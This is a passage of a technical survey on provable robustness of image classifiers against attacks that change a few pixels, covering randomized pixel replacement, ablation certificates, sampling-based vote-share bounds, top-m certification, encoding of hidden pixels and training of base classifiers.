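These sums are hard to calculate for ImageNet-sized images. With κ = 0.1, the chance that a copy keeps every value is 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, while double-precision numbers only go down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Working with logarithms avoids the underflow but introduces rounding errors that nobody can bound, so the resulting certificate would not be a proof. Lee and colleagues instead chose κ as a whole percentage. Every probability is then a whole number divided by (100K)^d, and a program can add and compare whole numbers of any length exactly. Finally, they rounded the required share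 up at the twentieth decimal, which is safe because a stricter requirement can't cause a vulnerable image to be certified.

The exact calculation took about four days for each combination of κ and r on ImageNet, and less than a second on MNIST. It only has to run once for each image size, and different settings can run in parallel, but it is too slow for inputs that are much larger or whose length varies.

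Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, removed the dependence on input size. They noticed that the greedy rule sorts copies by ratio alone, so grouping them by (u, v) is unnecessary. For example, let the original be (0, 0, 0), the altered image (1, 0, 0) and κ = 0.8. The eight possible copies fall into six groups by (u, v). The copies (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are in different groups because they differ from the original in one and two pixels, but both have ratio 1/4 because only the first pixel affects the ratio.

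We can ignore the positions where the two images agree, because each outcome there has the same probability under both images and these probabilities sum to 1. For black-and-white images this leaves r + 1 regions, one for each number of changed pixels that flipped in the copy, and their probabilities follow the binomial distribution. With more levels, let m be the number of changed positions that show the original value minus the number that show the attacker's. The likelihood ratio is (κ/β)^m, and m runs from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 regions. This count doesn't depend on d or the number of levels, and the ratios are already in order, so the regions don't need sorting.

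For two flipped pixels with κ = 0.8, the three regions have probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 under the original image, and 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64 under the altered one. A class whose votes fill the first two regions gets 0.36 of the votes under the altered image. It needs another 0.14 from the last region to reach 0.5. That region is 16 times as likely under the altered image, so the extra votes make up 0.14/16 = 0.00875 of the votes under the original image. The required share under the original image is therefore 0.64 + 0.32 + 0.00875 = 0.96875.

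On ImageNet, this method took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days and gave the same certified accuracies. These times exclude running the network on the copies, which takes equally long for both methods. Jia and colleagues proved that the ablation certificate is tight for the top label's share, so Bojchevski and colleagues are mistaken on this point when they describe it as giving up tightness for speed.

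The short calculation makes it easy to see how the required share grows:

| Changed values r | Two levels, κ = 0.8 | 256 levels, κ = 0.4 | 256 levels, κ = 0.2 | 256 levels, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.8976 | 0.6969 | 0.5965 |
| 2 | 0.9688 | 0.9980 | 0.8537 | 0.6830 |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 0.9991 | 0.9790 | 0.7606 |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 0.99999 | 0.9949 | 0.8302 |

With 256 levels and κ = 0.4, the share of votes the label needs on the original image rises from 90% for one changed value to 99.8% for two. With two changes, the attacker's values outnumber the surviving original ones in about 64% of the altered copies, so the label has to win some of those copies to hold half of the altered votes. Almost every copy of the original must then already vote for the label, because those copies are at least 170 times rarer under the original image and the worst classifier takes them from the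 label first. Ablation with the same fraction visible would have Δ = 0.64 at this radius and could certify nothing. Random pixel replacement can therefore certify a slightly larger radius for labels with nearly all the votes. In practice this advantage soon ends, because at r = 4 the label needs 99.999%, more than Lee and colleagues could establish with 100,000 sampled copies.

The certificate so far uses only the winner's share of the votes, but Bojchevski and colleagues also give a version that uses the runner-up's share. The worst classifier fills the winner's share from the highest ratio downwards, as before, and the runner-up's from the lowest ratio upwards. In the black-and-white example with κ = 0.8, suppose the winner has 85% of the votes and no other label has more than 5%. The winner's share is below the 87.5% that the first version requires. But one flipped pixel can reduce it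 to 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 = 40% at worst and raise the runner-up's to at most 4 × 0.05 = 20%, so the label is safe.

### Different flip rates for zeros and ones

Flipping all pixels at the same rate works poorly for some data. Bojchevski and colleagues worked mainly with graphs, where a 1 records an edge between two nodes and almost all entries are 0. In Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, flipping 1% of the entries adds about 79,000 false edges, or 28 per paper, while the average paper has 6 real ones. The noise obscures the graph's structure long before it is strong enough for a useful guarantee.

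Their scheme therefore flips a 0 to a 1 with probability λ₀ and a 1 to a 0 with probability λ₁. The threat model likewise separates the attacker's changes into additions (0 to 1) and deletions (1 to 0). For s additions and t deletions there are s + t + 1 regions, again ordered by the number of flips among the changed entries. The only difference is that s of these entries now flip with one probability and the other t with another.

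Using different flip rates for zeros and ones can lower the share of votes a label needs to withstand a single change. With both rates at 0.1, that share is 94.4% for either an addition or a deletion. With λ₀ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.6, a copy shows a 1 at a deleted entry with probability 0.4 under the original input and 0.01 under the altered one. In the worst case, the label first wins all the copies that show a 1 there, so it needs another 0.49 of the altered votes to reach half. These correspond to 0.49 × 0.6/0.99 ≈ 0.297 of the original votes, so the required share is 0.4 + 0.297 = 69.7%. For one addition it is 82.5%. Both shares are lower than with equal rates, although the noise adds only a tenth as many false ones.

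The Cora-ML table, which records the words that occur in each paper, is also sparse, with ones in fewer than 2% of its entries. With both rates at 0.1, the certificate covered an average of 2.03 changed entries per paper, compared with 2.01 for ablation with a fifth of the entries visible. With λ₀ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.6, the certificate covered 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. Setting λ₀ = 0, so that no false ones were created, and λ₁ = 0.8 raised the number of deletions covered to 18.66 but lowered the number of additions to 2.14.

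Not all of these figures are L0 radii. An L0 radius of r must hold for every split of r changes into additions and deletions, so the weaker direction limits it. On black-and-white MNIST, where most pixels are background, lowering λ₀ from 0.2 to 0.1 with λ₁ kept at 0.2 certified more images against deletions and about as many against additions. The vote share required to certify one change rises from 87.5% to 88.9% for a deletion and to 93.8% for an addition, so the improvement must come from the base classifier, which votes more consistently when the background is cleaner.

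### Rounded Gaussian noise

For black-and-white images, a Gaussian certificate is an alternative. Flipping r pixels moves the image by a Euclidean distance of √r, so the Gaussian certificate also covers flipped pixels, without the looseness that makes it so weak for colour images. But Lee and colleagues showed that their pixel-replacement certificate is at least as strong as the Gaussian one whenever the base classifier sees only rounded pixels.

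Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel and round the result to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. A pixel keeps its value with probability Φ(0.5/σ), the chance that the noise does not push it across the threshold. The rounded copy is therefore exactly a copy under random pixel replacement with κ = Φ(0.5/σ), and κ = 0.8 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.594. A base classifier that works on the rounded copies has the same vote shares under either description of the noise, so both certificates apply to it.

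They give different answers. Under Gaussian noise, a label with share p keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √r/σ)

after r flips, in the form that Delattre and colleagues use. For p = 0.96 and r = 1 this is 52.7%, and the discrete certificate guarantees 84%. To certify one flip, the Gaussian formula requires a share of 95.4% instead of 87.5%, and for two flips 99.1% instead of 96.9%.

The Gaussian certificate covers classifiers that see the raw noisy values, but the classifier here sees only rounded ones. A noisy value of −0.9 is about 53 times as likely if the pixel was 0 as if it was 1, while a value of 0.4 is only 1.3 times as likely. A worst-case classifier that saw the raw values could exploit this difference. Both values round to 0, which is 4 times as likely if the pixel was 0 as if it was 1. Each certificate takes a minimum over classifiers, and the discrete one takes it over a subset of those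 the Gaussian one covers, so its minimum cannot be lower.

On one MNIST network, the discrete certificate gave an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels, and the Gaussian formula gave 1.80. Lee and colleagues had chosen κ = 0.8 because it gave the best Gaussian certificates, so the comparison did not favour the discrete certificate. A second network that received Gaussian noise without rounding reached 2.38. The argument depends on having only two levels.

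### What a decision tree adds

Rounding tightens the certificate because the proof can then use a known property of the base classifier. Lee and colleagues extended this idea to decision trees, which label an input by testing one feature after another. They required binary features and allowed each feature to appear in only one test in the tree.

The vote share of such a tree can be computed without sampling. At each test, a copy follows the branch for the feature's true value with probability κ and the other branch with probability β. Multiplying and adding these probabilities from the leaves up to the root gives the exact share.

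The worst attack is just as easy to find. Changing a feature swaps κ and β at the one test that uses it and affects nothing else. For each test and each budget r, the algorithm finds the lowest share an attacker can reach in the part of the tree below that test. It tries every way of dividing the budget between the two branches, with and without changing the feature at the test itself. The result at the root is the exact minimum over all attacks on r features.

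Suppose a decision tree takes seven black-and-white pixels, all white, and κ = 0.6. It tests one pixel, then one of two others depending on the result, then one of the remaining four, and outputs "yes" if that last pixel is white. Whichever path a randomized copy takes, the last pixel tested is white with probability 0.6, so "yes" gets 60% of the votes. A certificate that uses only this share fails, because one flip could reduce the share to 40%. But in this tree, flipping any of the three pixels that only determine the path doesn't change the share, and the last pixel tested most often is reached in just 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of copies. Flipping that pixel lowers the share by 0.36 × 0.2 = 7.2 points to 52.8%, so the label is still "yes".

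Lee and colleagues compared the exact worst-case probability with the classifier-independent bound on Bace, a set of 1,513 molecules with 1,024 binary features each, where the task is to predict a biochemical property. The exact probability was higher by 0.358 on average with one changed feature and by 0.402 with two. These gaps are large for probabilities, and they come entirely from knowing how the classifier uses its input. The recursion works because each feature affects a single test. In a convolutional network, every pixel feeds many units whose effects mix in later layers, so one cannot divide the attacker's budget among separate branches in this way.

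## Estimating vote shares by sampling, for one label and for several

The certificates so far take the vote shares as known, but running a neural network on every possible copy is infeasible, so one has to estimate the shares from a random sample. An estimate that is too high can produce a false certificate, while one that is too low only reduces the certified radius, so the procedure needs a lower bound that is very unlikely to exceed the true share. Levine and Feizi took their procedure unchanged from Cohen and colleagues, who had designed it for Gaussian noise.

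### One sample to choose the label, another to measure it

1. Draw a small number of copies, n₀, run the base classifier on them and note the most frequent label, A.
2. Draw n new copies and count the votes for A. Call the count n_A.
3. From n_A, compute a lower bound L that exceeds A's true share with probability at most α.
4. If L is above one half, return A with the largest r for which L − Δ > 1/2. Otherwise abstain.

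Step 3 uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If A's true share is p, A's count follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. L is the value of p at which a count of n_A or higher has probability exactly α. The method uses no normal approximation, so the error rate holds for any n and any share. Statistical software can compute L as the α-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters n_A and n − n_A + 1.

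Using the same sample to choose the label and to bound its vote share could push the error rate above α. Suppose two labels each have exactly half of the votes, and α = 0.05. For a label chosen beforehand, L exceeds one half in at most 5% of samples. If the same sample also chose the label, an error could occur with either label, and the error rate could reach 10%. With two samples, if the first stage chooses A but another label has the majority, A has less than half of the votes, and the second sample almost always leads to an abstention.

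### A digit with 8,800 votes out of 10,000

For example, with an MNIST digit, k = 45 and α = 0.05, most votes in the first sample of 1,000 copies go to "7". In the second sample, "7" gets 8,800 of 10,000 votes. The lower bound is L = 0.8745, because a label with a true share of 87.45% would get 8,800 or more votes in only 5% of such samples.

For seven changed pixels, Δ is 0.3399 and 0.8745 − 0.3399 = 0.5346, which is above one half. For eight, Δ is 0.3782 and the difference is 0.4963, which is below one half, so the certified radius is 7.

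Allowing for sampling error reduces this image's certified radius from eight pixels to seven. The observed share of 88% is just above the 87.8% that a radius of eight requires, so treating it as the true share would have certified eight. With this sample size, the label needs at least 8,836 votes to reach a radius of eight and at least 5,083 to avoid an abstention.

### What the guarantee covers on the altered image

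L depends only on the original image. If L is correct, the certificate holds against every alteration of up to seven pixels, so the chance of error does not grow with the number of attacks tried. That chance applies to each image separately. Over the 10,000 test images of MNIST, α = 0.05 allows up to 500 overestimated shares on average, and α = 0.001 allows up to 10. Fewer certificates will be wrong, because an overestimate matters only when L passes a threshold that the true share does not reach.

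The certificate concerns the ideal vote, taken over all possible copies. Levine and Feizi point out that it does not directly cover the label obtained by sampling copies of the altered image. That label comes from a separate prediction procedure, also from Cohen and colleagues, which draws new copies and compares the two most frequent labels. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced the gap between them, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the more frequent label. The chance that it returns a label other than the ideal winner is at most α. The draws must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them in advance could alter the pixels that appear most often in the copies.

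An attacker who stays within the certified radius can therefore still cause an abstention. Suppose the digit above had received 8,836 votes, just enough for a radius of 8. Eight changed pixels might leave "7" with barely more than half of the ideal vote. If one rival holds the rest, the prediction procedure with 10,000 copies and α = 0.05 requires 5,099 votes for the leader, and it would abstain about 95% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest also certifying a margin, which for ablation only requires replacing the one half in step 4 with a larger number. With 0.52, the procedure abstains about 2% of the time in the worst case at 10,000 copies.

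Classifiers rarely abstain on unaltered images if the sample is large. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies for each prediction. Their MNIST classifier with k = 45 abstained on 0.45% of the test images, and their ImageNet classifier with k = 1,000 abstained on none of 400 images. In the Gaussian experiments on ImageNet, at α = 0.001, the abstention rate was 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

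The prediction procedure can also return a label without a majority, since it only compares the top two labels. The certification procedure with the majority condition abstains in that case, so accuracy on unaltered images can be higher than certified accuracy at r = 0.

### Ten times as many copies, the same medians

Levine and Feizi ran most of their experiments with 1,000 + 10,000 copies and α = 0.05. Lee and colleagues had used 100 + 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 for random pixel replacement. For a fair comparison, Levine and Feizi repeated their certifications with those settings, using the best k for each dataset. The median certified radius stayed at 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet.

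To certify eight pixels on MNIST, a label needs 88.36% of the sampled votes under the first setting and 88.14% under the second. The stricter α offsets part of the gain from the larger sample, leaving a difference of 0.22 percentage points. The required share rises by 3.8 points from seven pixels to eight and by 3.6 from eight to nine, so only an image very close to a threshold gets a different radius. On ImageNet with k = 1,000, each additional pixel near r = 16 raises the required share by about 1.4 points, still several times the difference between the settings.

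Gaussian smoothing depends much more on the sample size than ablation does. Its radius has no upper limit as the share approaches 1, so a unanimous vote over more copies always certifies a larger radius, but the radius grows slowly. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies, all with the same label. Under ablation with k = 45, a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies certifies 11 pixels, and more copies would not increase that, because Δ exceeds one half at 12 pixels.

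### Bounding every label at once

The procedure above uses the majority condition, so it never estimates the runner-up's vote share. The runner-up condition requires simultaneous upper bounds on the vote shares of all the other labels.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed SimuEM, a method for bounding several labels' vote shares together, originally for Gaussian noise. With c possible labels, it computes a Clopper–Pearson bound with failure probability α/c for each label, a lower bound for the label to be certified and an upper bound for each of the others. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the c failure probabilities, which is α (the Bonferroni correction). Jia and colleagues rejected two textbook methods for the same task. One requires an expected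 count of at least five for every label, and many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels receive almost no votes. The other reaches the stated confidence only approximately.

The looseness that Levine and Feizi worried about with many classes is small when the sample is large, because a bound widens very slowly as its allowed failure probability shrinks. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.001, that probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million for each bound, which makes the bound about one and a half times as wide.

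In the ImageNet example from the ablation proof (45% of the votes for the leading label, 10% for the next, k = 1,000), the majority condition certifies nothing. If the votes of 100,000 copies split in exactly these shares, SimuEM gives a lower bound of 44.25% for the leader and an upper bound of 10.46% for the runner-up, a lead of 33.8 points. This exceeds 2Δ for nine changed pixels, which is 33.1 points, so the radius is 9, the same as with exact shares.

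Jia and colleagues tested SimuEM with ablation on 500 test images each from CIFAR-10 (k = 50) and ImageNet (k = 1,000), using 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. Against one changed pixel, it raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.2% to 63.4% on ImageNet. These gains, 21 and 16 images, come from counting the same kind of vote more carefully, with no change to the randomization. For one changed pixel on CIFAR-10, the majority condition requires 54.9% of the votes, while the runner-up condition requires only a lead of 9.8 points.

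In the Gaussian experiments of Jia, Cao and colleagues, SimuEM certified more images at small radii and the simpler method certified more at large ones. A large radius requires the winner to have nearly all the votes. The remaining share is then already a good bound on the runner-up, and splitting α among the labels only lowers the winner's bound. For ablation, SimuEM certified more images at every reported radius, from one pixel to five. Running both methods on an image and keeping the larger radius requires running each at α/2, because either could fail.

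### Certifying that a label stays in the top m

Many services return several labels, and a user may only need the correct one to be among them. A top-m prediction consists of the m labels with the largest vote shares. Jia and colleagues proved a certificate for top-m predictions too.

Let L be the lower bound for the label in question. Take the m rivals with the largest upper bounds and sort these bounds from smallest to largest. Write Q_t for the sum of the t smallest. The label stays in the top m after any change to r pixels if

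L − Δ > (Q_t + Δ)/t for at least one t from 1 to m.

(The full theorem also rounds the shares to whole numbers of copies, as for a single label.)

To push the label out, an attacker has to lift m rivals above it. The attacker controls the copies that show a changed pixel, a fraction Δ of the total, and has to divide them among the rivals. The t weakest of the m rivals together start with at most Q_t and gain at most Δ, so their average share on the altered image is at most (Q_t + Δ)/t. At least one of them has a share no higher than this bound, so the label keeps its place if its own share is above the bound. With m = 1, this is the runner-up condition.

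We try every t in the theorem because some rivals can beat the label without gaining any votes from the attack. Suppose that on ImageNet with k = 1,000 a label has 30% of the votes and its three strongest rivals have 35%, 15% and 5%. We want to know whether the label stays in the top three, and we treat the shares as exact to keep the arithmetic simple. With seven changed pixels, Δ is 13.1%.

- With t = 1, the weakest rival could rise from 5% to 18.1%, and the label could fall to 16.9%. This does not certify the label.
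- With t = 2, the two weaker rivals have at most 20% + 13.1% = 33.1% between them, an average of 16.6%. The label's 16.9% is higher, so at least one of the two stays behind it.
- With t = 3, the 35% of the strongest rival raises the average to 22.7%, and the test fails.

One success is enough, so the label is certified to stay in the top three when an attacker changes seven pixels. Bounding each rival separately would certify only six, because it assumes the attacker can use the same copies for two rivals at once.

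For m = 1 this certificate is tight, as the ablation proof showed. For larger m, Jia and colleagues proved that no method can certify more than one additional pixel from the same bounds. This gap of one pixel is possible because an attacker cannot split a copy between two labels. To show that r + 1 pixels could defeat the label, one constructs a base classifier that uses the attacker's copies to raise the weak rivals to a common share. If the copies do not divide evenly, one rival may end up one copy short, and the label may stay just ahead of it. Changing another pixel gives the attacker more copies and removes the shortfall. One copy is less than 10⁻⁷³ of the vote on an MNIST image, so the gap can appear only when the two sides of the inequality are almost exactly equal at r + 1, which should never happen in practice.

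The table gives the certified accuracies, in percent, that Jia and colleagues report. The columns marked "majority" use the majority condition, and the others use SimuEM.

| Changed pixels | CIFAR-10, top-1, majority | CIFAR-10, top-1 | CIFAR-10, top-3 | ImageNet, top-1, majority | ImageNet, top-1 | ImageNet, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 86.0 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 73.0 |
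| 3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 71.2 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 78.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 69.2 |

Against five changed pixels, the right label is provably among the top three for 78.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of the ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 figure is less impressive than it looks, since three labels picked at random would include the right one 30% of the time, compared with 0.3% on ImageNet. A top-3 certificate based on Gaussian noise, converted from Euclidean distance to pixels, reached 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% on ImageNet, also for five changed pixels.

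The theorem applies to any kind of feature, not just pixels. Jia and colleagues also applied it to ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, which their base classifier takes as input in the form of sets of points. They kept 16 points in each copy. When an attacker could modify 50 points, the certified accuracy was 57.0% for the top label and 77.5% for the top three.

### The price in network runs

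Each copy needs one forward pass, a complete run of the network on one input. Certifying an image takes 11,000 passes with Levine and Feizi's settings and 100,100 with the stricter settings, while an ordinary classifier needs one pass to classify one.

Cohen and colleagues timed the stricter settings for Gaussian noise on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network, and an ImageNet image 110 seconds with a 50-layer one. Ablation should take about as long with the same networks, because it needs the same number of passes and adds only a few input channels to mark the hidden pixels. At that speed, 500 ImageNet images would take about 15 hours and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images almost 42. With 11,000 copies, an ImageNet image would take about 12 seconds.

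Because of the computation required, Levine and Feizi certified 400 ImageNet images rather than the full validation set. On CIFAR-10, they found that a 50-layer network labeled ablated images slightly more accurately than an 18-layer one for most values of k, but they computed their certificates with the smaller network because running the larger one 10,000 times per image took too much computation.

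Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction under Gaussian noise took 0.15 seconds, but the abstention rate was 12%. A user could classify every image this way and run the full certification only where a proof matters. Because the copies are independent, several graphics cards can share the work, though the total computation stays the same. Deterministic certificates avoid sampling.

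## Experiments on encoding missing pixels and training the base classifier

The certificate works with any base classifier, but the radius it proves depends on how often that classifier recognizes an image from a small fraction of its pixels. That frequency depends on how the input encodes hidden pixels and how the classifier is trained on ablated images.

### Why a hidden pixel must not look black

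A neural network takes numbers as input, so NULL must be encoded numerically. Encoding it as 0 would be ambiguous, because 0 already means black on a grey scale from 0 to 1. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so a visible background pixel would have the same value as a hidden one. The input would then show the visible strokes but not which areas are known to be empty, such as the left side that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

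A poor choice of NULL lowers accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the proof holds for any fixed replacement value. Jia and colleagues list the median pixel value, the mean and a special symbol as options. A median or mean has to be fixed in advance, for example from the training images, so that the attacker cannot influence it.

Levine and Feizi wanted NULL, which marks a hidden pixel, to differ from every real colour and to be equally far from all of them, so that the network would not tend to treat it as one colour in particular. They therefore doubled the number of channels. A grey pixel with value s becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and medium grey is (0.5, 0.5). NULL is (0, 0). If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two channels, NULL is at distance 1 from every shade. In Euclidean distance, NULL is closer to medium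 grey (0.71) than to black or white (1).

The first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums over small windows of the input. With this encoding, a filter that weights both channels equally counts the visible pixels in its window, so the network can easily detect missing pixels.

A colour pixel becomes six numbers: red, green, blue, 1 − red, 1 − green and 1 − blue. An ablated pixel (NULL) becomes six zeros. Only the network's first layer has to change, to accept six channels instead of three. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* describes ablation as zeroing out pixels, which is accurate for the six channels but not for the original three, where three zeros encode black.

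On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi scaled the colours to between 0 and 1 before encoding them. On ImageNet they first normalized each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so s can be negative or greater than 1. A channel at its average value becomes (0, 1), one two standard deviations below average becomes (−2, 3), and one two standard deviations above becomes (2, −1). Each pair still adds up to 1, so NULL, encoded as (0, 0), still differs from every colour. But the summed distance to NULL is now 1 for the average value, 5 for the dark one and 3 for the bright one, so NULL is closer to medium colours than to extreme ones. Levine and Feizi note that NULL is no longer equidistant from all colours, but they do not measure whether this reduces accuracy.

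### Painting hidden pixels in the average colour

A simpler encoding keeps the original channels and sets every hidden pixel to the mean value of the training set, much as Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran did in their uncertified defence. Levine and Feizi compared the two encodings at the values of k they considered best.

| Dataset | Encoding of NULL | Accuracy | Abstained | Median certified radius |
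|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 45 | doubled channels | 96.72% | 0.45% | 8 |
| MNIST, k = 45 | training-set mean | 96.27% | 0.43% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | doubled channels | 78.25% | 0.93% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 75 | training-set mean | 77.71% | 1.05% | 7 |

The accuracies differ by 45 MNIST images and 54 CIFAR-10 images out of 10,000. Levine and Feizi give one result per encoding, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The median radius changes only in whole pixels, so a small change in the vote shares can lower it from 8 to 7.

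The mean works almost as well because few real pixels have that value. On MNIST the mean is dark grey, while most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On CIFAR-10 a real pixel would have to match the mean in all three channels to be mistaken for a hidden one. Hidden pixels also make up 94% of an MNIST copy at k = 45 and 93% of a CIFAR-10 copy at k = 75, so most of the image is exactly the same colour, which the network can learn to ignore.

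The result does not extend to every replacement value. Levine and Feizi did not test black, the most common pixel value on MNIST. Random colours lower accuracy much more because they don't mark which pixels were replaced. Zeros are less of a problem when the visible positions never vary. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) sets hidden pixels to zero in a different scheme, where each of many small networks receives the same fixed set of positions in every image, so the hidden pixels need no marker.

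### Training on ablated copies

Levine and Feizi leave the vote out when training the base classifier. At each step, they take a minibatch (a small group of training images), hide all but k pixels of each image, and adjust the network to label these partly hidden images more accurately.

Levine and Feizi use the same k, the number of pixels left visible, in training as in testing. Each value of k therefore needs its own network, and they trained 20 for MNIST, six for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The proof does not require the two values to match, so a network trained at another k would still produce valid certificates, but it would have to label copies with more or fewer visible pixels than it was trained on.

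For performance reasons, all images in a training minibatch have the same pixels hidden. Training a CIFAR-10 network on 50,000 images with minibatches of 128 and 400 passes through the data uses about 156,000 different patterns, compared with 20 million if every image had a separate pattern on each pass. Each image still appears under 400 patterns, but the images within a minibatch are more alike. At test time, patterns are drawn independently for each image, as the certificate requires.

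Levine and Feizi used standard networks. Their MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. For CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with random crops and horizontal flips of the training images. For ImageNet they trained the 50-layer version, ResNet50, for 36 passes through the training data.

This kind of training suits models that learn in small steps from a stream of random copies. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that it generally rules out gradient-boosted decision trees, which often work best on tables of mixed data. They therefore used linear models as the base classifiers for ablation on two such tables, for predicting temperatures and house prices. The median certified radius was one feature on both.

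### Memorizing images from 7% of their pixels

The base classifier overfits heavily on CIFAR-10, doing much better on training images than on new ones. The table gives the percentage of ablated copies that each network in Levine and Feizi's experiments labeled correctly.

| Retained pixels k | ResNet18, training | ResNet18, test | ResNet50, training | ResNet50, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.16 | 57.72 | 83.89 | 57.58 |
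| 50 | 96.63 | 68.29 | 96.91 | 69.45 |
| 75 | 99.33 | 74.08 | 99.09 | 75.22 |
| 100 | 99.76 | 77.88 | 99.66 | 79.54 |
| 125 | 99.91 | 80.48 | 99.78 | 81.83 |
| 150 | 99.95 | 83.16 | 99.92 | 84.43 |

Levine and Feizi had not expected this, because the pixels are hidden at random and the network almost never sees the same copy of an image twice. There are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to choose 75 visible pixels out of 1,024, and each training image appears only 400 times. Two random copies of one image share only five or six visible positions on average.

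The result is less surprising given how much information a copy contains. Telling 50,000 training images apart takes about 16 bits, and a single colour pixel can carry up to 24 bits. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a copy can still identify its image even if the network has previously seen only pixels next to the visible ones. Hiding random pixels therefore does not prevent memorization, and neither did the random crops and flips.

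ResNet50 had a slightly smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the smaller network at every k except 25, although larger networks are usually expected to memorize more. Its test accuracy was 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points higher from k = 50 upwards and marginally lower at k = 25.

### From base accuracy to certified radius

The base classifier's accuracy on ablated test images equals the average vote share of the correct label. At k = 75, this is 74.08% for ResNet18. The smoothed classifier gets more images right (78.25%) because the correct label only needs the most votes.

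At k = 75, the majority condition requires 91.4% of the votes to certify seven changed pixels. Since seven is the median radius, at least half of the test images exceed that share. The average share over all the images is 74%, so the rest must average less than 57%. The votes on a typical image are therefore either nearly unanimous or badly split, and few images have a share close to the average.

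Certifying an eighth pixel would require 95.7%, 4.3 points more. ResNet50, which Levine and Feizi did not certify, gains only 1.1 points on average at this k, so it could easily leave the median at seven.

A better base classifier would help most at small k. At k = 75, even a unanimous vote certifies only nine pixels, and the actual median is already seven. At k = 25, a unanimous vote certifies 27 pixels because each changed pixel appears in only 2.4% of the copies. The actual median is only six, because the network correctly labels just 58% of copies that show so few pixels.

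The radius also depends on how one counts the votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained ablation networks with Levine and Feizi's published code and certified them with the method of Jia and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they obtained a median certified radius of 10 pixels at k = 15, with an accuracy of 64.7%. To certify 10 pixels at this k, the majority condition requires 63.8% of the votes, but the runner-up condition requires only a lead of 27.6 percentage points over the second-placed class. They list a median of 7 for the original certificate, so better use of the votes raised the median radius by three pixels without a change in the training method.

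### Newer base classifiers

Two image-recognition techniques developed since 2019 seem well suited to ablated copies. One is masked-image pretraining, in which a network learns to reconstruct the hidden parts of images before it learns to label them. The other uses a separate model to fill in the missing pixels before classification. Nobody appears to have published certified pixel counts for randomized ablation with either technique, although this is less certain for 2025 and 2026 than for earlier years. Jia and colleagues and Hammoudeh and Lowd both trained their ablation networks with the 2019 code. Other recent work on certified pixel counts does not use an ablated base classifier. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025), for example, verifies ordinary networks directly.

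The closest results are for other threat models. *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, from 2022, adds Gaussian noise to masked-image pretraining and uses the pretrained network as the base classifier for Gaussian smoothing. Its smaller model matched or exceeded the certified accuracy of an earlier model with ten times as many parameters, and its larger model set a new record on ImageNet. But these certificates limit the Euclidean size of the attack, which converts poorly into a number of changed pixels.

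In defenses against patch attacks, where the attacker controls one connected area, the ablated copies also show a connected area. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that vision transformers have improved certificates against these attacks, in one case after pretraining on a task built from such partial images. A vision transformer divides the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each square as one input unit, called a token. If a whole square is hidden, the network can omit its token and needs no NULL.

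This doesn't work when the visible pixels are scattered. A 224-by-224 image has 196 such squares, and with k = 1,000 random pixels visible, only about one square on average contains none of them. Almost every token would mix a few real pixels with about 250 hidden ones, so the hidden pixels within each square would still need an encoding.

A transformer could avoid the problem by treating each pixel as its own token and leaving out the ablated ones. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that pixel-token networks perform well in classification and masked-image pretraining, though they consider them less practical because of the computation required. Ablation would remove much of that computation. On CIFAR-10 with k = 75, the network would receive 75 tokens instead of 1,024, and the number of comparisons between pairs of tokens, which account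 for most of the computation on long inputs, would fall to about 0.5% of the original. Nguyen and colleagues did not compute certificates.

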